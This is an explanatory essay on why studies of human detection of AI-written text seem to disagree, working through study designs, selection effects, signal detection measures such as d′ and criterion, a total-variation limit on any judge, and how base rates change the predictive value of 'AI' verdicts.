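# How selection effects, base rates and labels distort human judgments of AI-written text

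## Why studies of AI text seem to contradict each other

AI text is text that a language model wrote wholly or mostly. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from a very large body of writing how to produce more of it. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program over 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026. They found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages, and on more than a third of those that had appeared since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

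Many studies have tested whether readers can recognize AI-written text, and their results seem to conflict. Jeff Hancock, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his collaborators showed people profiles from OkCupid, Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru. According to Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), the readers told AI profiles from human ones with 50 to 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer report that the majority vote of five readers was wrong about only one of 300 articles. In Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), readers were right 46.6% of the time, which over more than 16,000 judgments is too far below half to be due to chance.

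People's opinions of their own ability add to the apparent contradictions. In Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, a poll of 1,509 US adults from the summer of 2025, 57% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether AI had made a text, image or video. When Pew Research Center asked Americans a similar question, 53% were not too confident or not at all confident. Only 16% of Verasight's respondents were very confident, so people who can always tell are probably rarer than online arguments suggest. Confidence is also a poor guide to ability. In Russell and colleagues' study, readers who seldom or never wrote with language models did about as well as chance, but their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. Resume Now, a commercial careers site, reports that 74% of the US workers it surveyed said they could identify AI content and that 48% failed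 when they tried. If the test had two possible answers, about 50% would have failed by guessing.

### Recognisable and good are different things

Some of the conflict comes from confusing whether readers can recognise AI text with whether the text is any good. A reader can recognise AI text without having found a flaw in it.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers with short justifications to 60 scenarios, only some of them moral dilemmas, from people and from two models of the GPT-3.5 family. They then asked 153 other people who had written each answer, with a bonus of 5 cents for every correct identification, and whether they agreed with it. The readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time with one model and 71% with the other, which is high for this literature. Although they could often recognise the AI answers, they had no overall preference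 for the human ones. They agreed more with people on the non-moral questions and more with the models on the most distressing moral ones, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Agreement is not quite the same as quality, however, and the two models are several years old.

The reverse also happens, when readers prefer one set of texts but cannot say which set came from a machine. In the poetry study by Porter and Machery, readers who had to name the source did worse than chance, while those who rated the poems scored the AI ones higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of the 230 raters who had no information about who wrote the poems, and the AI poems again scored higher. Readers evidently perceived some difference between the two sets, since they preferred one of them. But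 a high rating from one group of readers doesn't settle the question of quality. Davis (2024) disagreed in a reply to Porter and Machery titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*.

### The kinds of study

In the simplest design, a reader sees one text and says whether AI wrote it. Russell and colleagues used this design with batches of 60 articles, half of them written by humans. With an even split and two possible answers, guessing is right 50% of the time on average, which is what "no better than chance" usually means.

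Small changes to a study's design, such as adding a third answer, can make 50% the wrong baseline. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), an experiment with research abstracts, readers could also answer that a person had written the text and a language model had edited it. Guessing among three answers gives an accuracy of about 33%, and the readers did no better. They chose "entirely AI" only about 10% of the time. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, overall human accuracy was 19%, but the raters could answer "mixture", and often did. Of 30 purely human texts, they called 12 a mixture, 13 AI and 5 human, so only those 5 counted as correct. The raters did badly by any standard, but the extra answer accounts for much of the gap between 19% and 50%.

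The mix of human and AI texts in a study also matters. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people, who rated each fragment on a sliding scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Average scores for machine and human fragments hardly differed, and Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell them apart. However, about 98% of the fragments were AI text. On a yes-or-no task, a participant who always answered "machine" would have scored 98%. If the judgments were split in the same proportion as the fragments, only about 46 were of human writing, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. This mix makes sense for the study's main purpose, which was to compare AI models with one another, but it provides weaker support for a general claim about human readers.

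Other researchers show participants two texts, one human and one AI, and ask which is which. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. Both passages continued the same original text, one written by its author and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants who got no feedback chose correctly 55.4% of the time, while those who were told the right answer after every pair averaged 65.1%. Scores from pairs are not interchangeable with scores from single texts, because the reader of a pair knows that exactly one is AI text and only has to decide which looks more like it. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same task was easier with pairs.

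Other studies measure quality by having readers score a text for traits such as beauty or clarity, or pick the better of two. The most informative version is a blind test, in which judges do not know who wrote the text, though they may still suspect or know that some texts are by AI. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), each participant read 12 haiku in random order, six by people and six by AI, knowing that both kinds were present but not which was which. They gave their impressions of each poem and also guessed its author. Readers in that position may well try to identify the author while rating a poem, and it is hard to keep the two tasks from influencing each other.

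Blind ratings can also differ from the raters' stated opinions. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific passages with a language model's paraphrases of them and tended to favour the paraphrases for clarity. Yet the five raters interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing. People can dislike AI writing in general and still like particular examples of it, but a survey of attitudes will record only the dislike.

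In a labelled comparison, researchers change the stated author of a text but not its words. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes research of this kind, in which people judged creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they believed it was AI-assisted, even though the content was identical. Because both groups read the same text, the results show the effect of the label and provide no evidence about how well AI writes. People still regularly cite such results in arguments about the quality of AI text.

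Finally, some studies, such as Bestvater and colleagues' survey of webpages, observe text already in circulation without setting anyone a task. A detection program classified the pages without human readers, so the survey's accuracy depends on that program. As a rough check, the program flagged about 1% of .com pages in samples from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have written any of them, and 9.35% by early 2026. False alarms at the earlier rate could account for only a small part of the later figure. Counts like these estimate how much AI text is in circulation, but they don't measure whether readers notice it.

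### A review of thirty studies

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) collected scattered results but chose not to average them, which would be the obvious way to reconcile them. A search of Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for work from 2025 and 2026 returned 22,541 records, sorted by relevance. Ramos screened the titles and abstracts of the first 1,200 and stopped there because the last 100 had included nothing eligible. Ramos then read 44 papers in full and kept 30, which cover voices and images as well as text.

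Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, but both extremes come from very small groups. The 28% comes from 20 university instructors who tried to identify machine translations from English into Arabic, and the 100% from two expert poets who both correctly identified the AI poem they were shown. In 17 of the studies, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers doubted that people could beat chance. In six, with 916 participants, they concluded that people could. In the other seven, they reached no clear conclusion.

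Ramos did not pool the figures because the studies differed too much in design, medium, participants and the outcome they measured. That seems right, since an average over translation instructors, poets, radiologists and children looking at pictures would not describe any real reader. Accuracy varied widely even within one of the studies, in which 21 women held typed conversations with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that the partner might be a chatbot identified it with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who did not know. One sentence in the instructions apparently changed accuracy by more than most of the disputed differences between studies, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain with so few participants.

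Ramos's overall conclusion, that people do not on average distinguish AI content reliably better than chance, calls for more caution than the decision not to pool the results. Only two of the 24 results on text were statistically above 50%, but Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each rater judged. With this method, a study with two or three raters can never count as above 50%, even if every answer is right, and a study with eight raters needs an accuracy of about 85%. Seven of the text studies had eight raters or fewer. In one of them, two people who assess applicants for a physical therapy programme recognised AI personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet the result does not count as above chance. The larger text studies support the conclusion better: 151 online consumers were right about 53.2% of restaurant reviews, and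 60 trainee teachers about 49.9% of school essays. But in another large study, 576 Hungarian readers of short narratives reached 66%. Ramos's search also missed the study by Russell and colleagues, in which readers were nearly perfect.

### Selection effects

A selection effect is a false impression that arises because the cases someone observes differ systematically from all the cases. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers, taken from the pages that Amazon shows first when it sorts by helpfulness. For one book, half of these critical reviews complained that AI had written it. A shopper who read only those reviews would think that about half of the book's readers suspected AI had written it. But the book had an average of 4.1 stars, so most of the people who rated it must have been fairly content, and they do not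 appear in the critical reviews. Every one of those reviews may be sincere and even correct, but the shopper would be wrong to generalize from them to all readers. Dibia notes that the sample captures the most visible criticism, not the overall experience of readers.

Self-selection occurs when people decide for themselves whether to join a sample, by choosing whether to read, answer or vote. In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a quiz in which readers chose between passages written by humans and by AI. More than 86,000 people took it and 54% preferred the AI versions, according to CollabWORK Hiring Insights' *54% of readers preferred the AI writing*. A sample that large makes random error negligible, but it doesn't remove any bias that comes from including only people who wanted to take a quiz about AI writing, or from how the passages were picked.

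### How human ratings train language models

Developers also use judgments of this kind to build the models. Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, describes the process, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a human evaluator picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices as preference data and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what score people would give any response, including responses that nobody has rated. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model, which has replaced the human raters but keeps whatever tastes and mistakes it learned from their choices. Read notes that the newspaper quiz closely resembles the rating stage. The rater usually compares one AI text with another,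 whereas the quiz-taker compares AI with human writing, but both choose between short passages side by side, and chatbots have been trained extensively to produce the passage people choose.

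## Telling ability apart from readiness to say "AI"

Whether readers classify a text correctly depends on how well they can tell AI text from human text and how readily they say "AI" when in doubt. A teacher who calls every essay AI will catch every AI essay, and one who never does will avoid accusing any honest student, but neither has shown any ability to tell the two apart. On an even mix of essays, both would score 50%. Most readers fall between these extremes, and an accuracy figure does not show how readily they say "AI".

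Signal detection theory separates ability from readiness. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone, but it applies wherever someone has to sort cases into two kinds. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a problem in medicine that resembles the disputes about AI text. Researchers found that radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray partly because of response bias, meaning that some needed more evidence than others before they would call an image abnormal.

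The theory needs two figures for each judge. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human texts that the judge calls AI.

### Two distributions and a cut-off

Suppose that a reader's impression of how AI-like a text seems can be expressed as a score. Most human texts score low, but a stiff press release may score high. AI texts vary too, but score higher on average. If the scores of each kind are normally distributed, a graph of them shows two overlapping bell curves, with the AI curve further to the right. The reader says "AI" whenever a text scores above a certain cut-off, perhaps without being aware of it. H is then the share of the area under the AI curve that lies above the cut-off, and F is the same share for the human curve.

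An example from Stanislaw and Todorov applies directly here. The scale is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, with the average human text at 0 and the average AI text at 2. With a cut-off at 0.5, the reader correctly labels 93% of the AI texts but also labels 31% of the human ones as AI. If the reader becomes more cautious and moves the cut-off to 2, the hit rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. On an even mix of texts, accuracy drops from 81% to 74%, although the texts look the same to the reader. The best cut-off here is 1, halfway between the averages, where accuracy is 84%, but a different share of AI text would call for a different cut-off.

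Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two bell curves. In this example it is 2, wherever the cut-off lies. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cut-off. It is positive when the reader is reluctant to say "AI" and negative when the reader says it readily.

### Calculating the two measures

Nobody can observe a reader's impressions, but H and F are enough to work out both distances. The calculation uses a function called z, which turns a share into a position on the normal curve. The z of a share p is the point, in standard deviations from the average, that has p of the curve below it. So z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1, and z(.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. The formulas are:

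d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

To see why the formulas work, put the average human text at 0, the average AI text at m and the cut-off at k. The AI average is m − k above the cut-off, so z(H) = m − k. The human average is k below it, so z(F) = −k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′ = m, the distance between the two averages. Because k cancels, d′ doesn't depend on how readily the reader says "AI". The formula for c gives k − m/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the averages. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in c, which reverses its meaning.

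If a reader has no bias toward either answer and half the texts are AI-written, a d′ of 0 means 50% correct, 1 means 69%, 2 means 84% and 3 means 93%.

The formulas break down when a judge has a rate of exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This often happens in short tests. One remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of texts of each kind. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study in which people judged whether their online teammates were AI, uses it in this form:

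corrected H = (hits + 0.5) / (number of AI cases + 1)

corrected F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (number of human cases + 1)

A judge who accuses none of 30 human texts gets a corrected F of 0.5/31, or .016, which makes z(F) −2.14. Another remedy changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of texts the rate is based on. In 1999, Stanislaw and Todorov called this the most common remedy but noted that it may be less satisfactory than the log-linear correction. No correction can make up for a short test. With four AI texts and four human ones, a perfect judge gets a log-linear d′ of only about 2.6.

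Some researchers treat "human" as the signal instead of "AI". In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a hit is a human voice that the listener calls human, and a false alarm is an AI voice that the listener calls human. With "AI" as the signal, H is 1 minus the published false-alarm rate, and F is 1 minus the published hit rate. This conversion doesn't change d′, so the listeners' d′ for generic AI voices is still 1.30. It does reverse the sign of c, and a reader who overlooks this will mistake a leaning towards "human" for a leaning towards "AI".

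When a judge sees one human and one AI text together and has to say which is which, no cut-off comes into it, because the judge can simply choose the one that reads as more AI-like. The formula is then:

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

The √2 comes from comparing two impressions, each with its own random variation. The difference between them has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, and the judge is right whenever that difference is above zero. In the study by Milička and colleagues, Czech readers chose correctly in 55.4% of pairs without feedback and 65.1% with it, which correspond to d′ values of about 0.19 and 0.55. Unbiased readers with the same sensitivity would judge single texts correctly about 54% and 61% of the time.

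### Examples from published rates

Russell and colleagues give enough detail to calculate both measures. In their first experiment, where GPT-4o wrote the AI articles, people who seldom or never wrote with language models had an average hit rate of 56.7%. The paper gives their false-alarm rate as 51.7% in one place and 52.5% in another, but d′ is about 0.1 with either. Five frequent users of language models, most of whom had to score at least 90% on these same articles to qualify as experts, had an average hit rate of 92.7% and an average false-alarm rate of 3.3%. Since z(.927) is 1.45 and z(.033) is −1.84, their d′ is about 3.3.

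| Judges in Russell and colleagues | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, first 60 articles | .567 | .517 | 52.5% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Experts, first 60 articles | .927 | .033 | 94.7% | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Annotator 4, all 300 articles | .973 | .060 | 95.7% | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| Annotator 5, all 300 articles | .933 | .013 | 96.0% | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The non-experts had almost no bias toward answering "AI" or "human". They did badly because they could hardly tell the texts apart, so a stricter or looser standard for answering "AI" would not have helped them. Their d′ was 0.1, which is not reliably different from zero with only 240 judgments in total.

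Annotators 4 and 5, two of the experts, were almost equally accurate but tended to make different errors. Over all five experiments, Annotator 4 classified 287 of the 300 articles correctly and Annotator 5 classified 288. Annotator 4 missed only four AI articles but mistook nine human ones for AI, while Annotator 5 missed ten AI articles and mistook two human ones for AI. An editor who wants to keep AI text out of a magazine might therefore prefer Annotator 4, but a student accused of cheating would be better off with Annotator 5.

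The same distinction matters when researchers test whether training works. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a training session that included 50 AI-made images and only seven real ones. That imbalance could have made analysts more willing to say "AI", which would have raised their hit rate without any gain in skill. But their d′ rose by 0.36, while c shifted towards "AI" by only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. So they had probably become better at telling AI-made images from real ones, though this may not extend to text.

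### Sensitivity below chance

A judge can also have a negative d′, which means they call human texts AI more often than they call AI texts AI. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge confuses the two answer buttons. When it persists over many judgments, the judge must be responding to a real difference between the texts but interpreting it the wrong way round. Someone who saw no difference would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, apart from chance variation.

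Response bias alone cannot make human texts look more AI-like than AI texts. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that a leaning towards "human" shifts the cut-off for all texts alike. It therefore lowers hits and false alarms together. But bias can produce very low accuracy if the mix of human and AI texts is uneven. Nearly all the news fragments in Loth and colleagues' study were AI text, so someone who always answered "human" would have been right about 2% of the time, with a d′ of zero. Low accuracy is therefore evidence of backward reading only if the mix is even or the study reports hits and false alarms separately.

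A pilot test in Laubrock's study of language models as judges shows that a low hit rate can have very different causes. Students in Germany wrote short chat messages, and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote messages on the same topics. Four models, including these two, then judged all the messages. However the question was worded, none of the four labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI, so by hit rate alone they all seem equally poor at detecting AI text.

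The models also gave confidence ratings, which can be used to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), or how often a randomly chosen AI message gets a higher "AI" rating than a randomly chosen human one. The AUC is equivalent to the proportion correct in a choice between two texts, so d′ is √2 · z(AUC). For Claude Opus 4.6, the AUC was between .69 and .90, depending on the wording, or a d′ between 0.7 and 1.8. Its ratings put the messages in roughly the right order, but its criterion was so strict that it rarely answered "AI". For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the AUC was between .20 and .34, or a d′ between −1.2 and −0.6. It rated the human messages as more AI-like, so reversing its answers would have helped but lowering its cut-off would not. People who judged the messages in a separate experiment had an AUC of .82, or a d′ of about 1.3.

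A judge who learns a rule from one kind of text and applies it to another can tend to call AI text human and human text AI. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the training of a small open model. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgments of the chat messages became inverted.

People can also interpret a cue backward. Russell and colleagues found that the non-experts in their study expected humans to write more grammatically than AI, but the human articles contained more errors. A reader who relied only on this expectation would have a negative d′. Most readers use several cues, and the ones they get backward may cancel out the ones they interpret correctly. Readers can therefore notice many differences between human and AI text and still have a d′ near zero.

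### A Turing test with 3,824 people

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, October 2026) is one of the largest studies to use these measures. People and GPT models read short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, and answered a question about what a character in each story was thinking or doing. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could identify the AI by its mistakes. Each of the 3,824 participants then read one story with two answers, one human and one AI. Half had to pick out the AI answer and half the human one. The AI answer came from GPT-4 in 119 pairs and from GPT-5 in 120. The models also took the same test as judges.

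People did better than chance in every condition. With GPT-4's answers, their d′ was 1.36 when they looked for the AI answer and 1.10 when they looked for the human one. With GPT-5's answers, these values fell to 0.77 and 0.27. People were more sensitive when asked to find the AI answer, even though finding either answer in a pair identifies the other. The decline from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fits the impression that newer AI text is harder to recognise, but the GPT-5 pairs also had new human answers, which may explain some of the decline.

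These figures are on a different scale from the d′ of a single-text study. Zhao and colleagues calculated z(H) − z(F) without adjusting for participants seeing two texts at once. *computing discriminability a d and bias with r*, by Pallier, gives the standard adjustment of dividing by √2. On the single-text scale, people's d′ was about 0.96 and 0.78 for GPT-4's answers and 0.54 and 0.19 for GPT-5's. Even these estimates are rough, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from four judgments in each order, and corrected the extreme rates. With so few judgments, d′ could not exceed about 2.56 before dividing by √2.

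Because everyone in this study had to choose one of two answers, the criterion (c) measures a leaning towards the first or the second answer and cannot measure readiness to say "AI". People showed no such leaning with GPT-4's answers, but GPT-4 as a judge strongly favoured the first answer, with a c of −0.72 when the task was to identify the AI.

GPT-4 is the clearest case of reading a cue backward. Its d′ was 0.79 when it had to find the AI answer, but −1.11 when it had to find the human answer in the same pairs. Length was the most informative difference between the answers, because GPT-4 wrote longer ones than people did. GPT-4 relied heavily on length in both tasks, but it treated the longer answer as the AI's in the first and as the human's in the second. GPT-5 didn't make this mistake, and its d′ was above 2 in both tasks, well above people's.

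Zhao and colleagues also tested how much information the answers contained about their source. A simple statistical model that used 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the source with 98.3% accuracy for GPT-4's answers and 92.5% for GPT-5's. People left much of this information unused. They still gave considerable weight to length when judging GPT-5's answers, although length no longer distinguished those answers from human ones.

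### Social media posts

The second study, *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), does measure readiness to say "AI", and it uses a wider range of material. Shen, Fan and colleagues recruited 765 people in the United States, India and Singapore through an online panel, plus 20 students. Each participant rated how likely it was that AI had made each of 30 items, drawn from a pool of 8,925 that included news, social media posts and phishing messages. Some items were text, some were images or video, and some combined the two.

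The average d′ was 1.64, but it ranged from 0.87 for social media posts with text alone to 2.83 for those that combined text with visuals. On an even mix of human and AI posts, an unbiased judge would be right about 67% of the time with text alone and 92% with text and visuals. Participants often identified the combined posts by a mismatch between the words and the picture, a clue that plain text doesn't offer, so the higher figure is not evidence that people are good at recognising AI text.

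The criterion was positive, meaning that participants leaned towards "human", especially with social media posts. Their hit rates would therefore make them look worse at spotting AI text than they were. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1.64 gets about 79% of an even mix right, so Shen and colleagues understate the average result when they describe it as only slightly better than guessing. The participants' leaning would have lowered their accuracy below 79%, but it does not reduce their ability to tell the two kinds apart.

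### Where the measures can mislead

The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the second assumption particularly doubtful, and here texts by many human authors may well vary more than texts by one model. Suppose human texts have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while AI texts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A cautious reader with a cut-off at 2 would label 6.7% of the AI texts and 9.1% of the human texts as AI. The formula then gives a negative d′, even though AI texts look more AI-like to this reader on average. So the rule that bias cannot push sensitivity below zero holds only if the two widths are about equal. A single pair of rates cannot reveal this problem, but confidence ratings can, because they show what would happen at several cut-offs. Laubrock's negative values come from such ratings,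 so this objection does not apply to them.

Averaging readers' hit and false-alarm rates before calculating d′ causes a different error. Take two readers who both have a d′ of 2. One is very suspicious, with a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, and the other is very cautious, with rates of 50% and 2%. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.3. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only judges who have similar biases and sensitivity. For Russell and colleagues' five experts, pooling gives a d′ of 3.3, close to the average of about 3.1 from calculating d′ for each expert separately with the log-linear correction.

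d′ depends on both the judge and the texts, since texts differ as much as readers do. Annotator 3, another of the experts, correctly identified 26 of 30 articles by GPT-4o as AI-written. The same person identified only five of 30 by OpenAI's later model o1-pro, and none when o1-pro was instructed to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The corrected d′ fell from 2.5 to 1.2 to −0.5, though the last figure depends on a single false alarm and is not evidence that Annotator 3 systematically mistook AI writing for human writing and vice versa. Annotator 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The other four experts had no such collapse, so the o1-pro articles were still recognizable to other readers.

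Annotator 3's criterion rose from about 0.2 to 1.5 and then 1.9, although the annotator probably didn't become much more reluctant to say "AI". The number of false alarms hardly changed, going from two to none to one out of 30, which suggests that the annotator was applying much the same standard to AI texts that no longer met it. Since c measures how far the cut-off is from the midpoint between the two bells, it rises when AI texts become more human-like, even if the cut-off doesn't move. A reader whose cut-off is one standard deviation above the average human text has a c of 0 when d′ is 2 and a c of 0.5 when d′ is 1. A leaning towards "human", such as the one Shen and colleagues found, may therefore come partly from better AI text rather than from more trusting readers.

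### The best that any judge could do

A low d′ shows that certain readers could not tell certain texts apart. Whether anyone could depends only on how much the two kinds of text overlap. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a standard statistical result that gives the limit. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a human source or an AI source, which produce each possible text x with probabilities P_H(x) and P_A(x). A judge who knows all these probabilities does best by naming the source more likely to produce the text at hand, but will still be wrong whenever the less likely source produced it.

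The size of the unavoidable error depends on the total variation distance, TV, between the sources:

TV = ½ · Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

smallest possible error = ½ · (1 − TV)

The sum runs over all possible texts. If the sources are identical, TV is 0 and the best possible judge is wrong half the time. If they never produce the same text, TV is 1 and a judge can be right every time. Suppose only three texts are possible. The human source produces them with probabilities of .6, .3 and .1, and the AI source with .1, .3 and .6. The differences are .5, 0 and .5, so TV is .5 and no judge can have an average error rate below 25%. This limit applies to any judge who sees only the text, whether a person, a detection program or a committee of experts.

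Researchers cannot calculate TV for real writing because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible essays. But they can set a lower limit on the best achievable accuracy, because the best possible judge must do at least as well as any actual one. In Russell and colleagues' study, non-experts were right 52.5% of the time on 60 articles, while experts averaged almost 95% on the same ones. The articles were therefore quite distinguishable, even though the non-experts could barely tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to GPT-5's answers in the Turing test, where a simple statistical model far outperformed people. Even if readers do no better than chance, that alone can never prove the texts were indistinguishable, since a better judge may exist.

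The limit also applies only to a particular pair of sources. Schnell stresses that human writing has no single distribution, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild sitting an exam write very differently, and that the output of one language model changes with its version and prompt. More text can never make the best possible judge worse, since that judge could ignore the addition, but it reduces the error only if the added text contains further evidence of its source.

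## How the expected share of AI text changes the verdict

When a judge calls a text AI-written, the chance that the judge is right depends on the share of AI text among the texts judged, as well as on the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate. If nobody in a class used AI, every accusation the teacher makes is false, however skilled the teacher is.

People easily confuse three shares of AI text. The true base rate is the share of AI texts among those a judge is reading. In their survey, Bestvater and colleagues put it at about 9% for .com webpages in early 2026, and newspapers and books have their own base rates. The believed rate is the share the judge expects. The built-in rate is the share researchers put into a study, usually half.

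In everyday reading, people seem to expect almost no AI text. University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 people in the United States read AI-written messages, such as an apology sent by email. Some were told that the author was a person, some that it was an AI, some that it could be either, and some were told nothing. According to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, readers who were told nothing assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer, so apparently they hardly considered the possibility of AI.

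*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) argues that people believe what others tell them until something makes them suspicious, and that a researcher's question about honesty is enough to do so. If the same holds for authorship, participants who are asked whether AI wrote a text probably expect far more AI text than they would outside the study.

The believed and true rates can also differ within a study. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges had to pick the human-written document from each pair, although both writers had AI available. In 54% of 1,999 pairs, they picked the document whose writer had been warned about AI detection. This result is evidence about which documents looked more human, but it does not measure accuracy, because the question wrongly implied that each pair contained one human text and one AI text.

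### From a verdict to a probability

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 texts, of which 90 are by AI. With the rates of Russell and colleagues' experts, H = .927 and F = .033, the judge will call about 83 of the 90 AI texts AI, along with about 30 of the 910 human ones. So 83 of the 113 accusations are right, or 74%. This share is the positive predictive value, PPV. With p for the base rate, the same calculation gives a general formula, which is a form of Bayes' rule:

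PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The numerator is the share of all texts that are AI-written and get called AI. The denominator adds the share that are human-written and get called AI. When half the texts are AI-written, the experts' PPV is 97%. The table shows how PPV falls as AI text becomes rarer, if H and F stay the same.

| Judges in Russell and colleagues | PPV at p = 50% | PPV at p = 9% | PPV at p = 1% |
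|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, first 60 articles | 97% | 74% | 22% |
| Non-experts, first 60 articles | 52% | 10% | 1% |
| Annotator 4, all 300 articles | 94% | 62% | 14% |
| Annotator 5, all 300 articles | 99% | 87% | 41% |

The non-experts' verdicts are almost worthless at any base rate. If 9% of texts are by AI, a text that a non-expert calls AI has a 10% chance of being by AI, and one that a non-expert calls human has an 8% chance. Annotators 4 and 5 were about equally accurate on an even mix of AI and human texts, but at 9%, more than a third of Annotator 4's AI verdicts would be false, compared with about one in eight of Annotator 5's.

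Bayes' rule is often easier to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after an "AI" verdict = [p / (1 − p)] · [H / F]

H/F is about 28 for the experts and 1.1 for the non-experts. An expert's accusation therefore multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 28, whatever they were before, while a non-expert's barely changes them. If a second expert also said "AI" and the two made their errors independently, the odds would rise by another factor of 28, and the PPV at a base rate of 9% would be about 99%. But their errors are probably not independent, because stiff human writing may look machine-written to both experts. Levine similarly notes that different judges tend to distrust the same awkward but honest people.

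The 74% figure is also imprecise because it rests on only five false alarms in 150 judgments of human articles. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 1.4% to 7.6%, which gives a PPV between 55% and 87% at a base rate of 9%. The human articles in Russell and colleagues' study also came from eight established American publications, such as the Associated Press and *Scientific American*. Experts might make more or fewer false alarms with student essays or company press releases.

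### How readily a judge should say "AI"

So far the judge's cut-off has stayed fixed while the base rate changed. A judge who knows that AI text is rare should require stronger evidence before labelling a text as AI-written, and signal detection theory defines exactly how much stronger it should be.

Measure a reader's impressions from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that the average human text is at −d′/2 and the average AI text at +d′/2. For a text that produces the impression x, the height of the AI curve divided by the height of the human curve is e^(d′x). Putting this ratio into Bayes' rule in place of H/F gives the odds that AI wrote this particular text:

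odds = [p / (1 − p)] · e^(d′x)

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the reader should say "AI" whenever the odds are above 1. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best criterion:

c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

On an even mix the logarithm is 0, so the best cut-off is at the midpoint for every reader. At p = .09 the logarithm is 2.31, and the best cut-off depends heavily on the reader's sensitivity. A reader with a d′ of 0.5, who would get about 60% right on an even mix, should use a criterion of 4.6. That reader would then label only about six in every million AI texts as AI, because hardly any text gives an impression strong enough to outweigh odds of ten to one.

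| d′ | Best criterion at p = 9% | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | almost 0 | almost 0 | – | 91.0% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3% | 0.2% | 58% | 91.1% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 44% | 1.6% | 74% | 93.5% |
| 3.3 | 0.7 | 83% | 0.9% | 90% | 97.6% |

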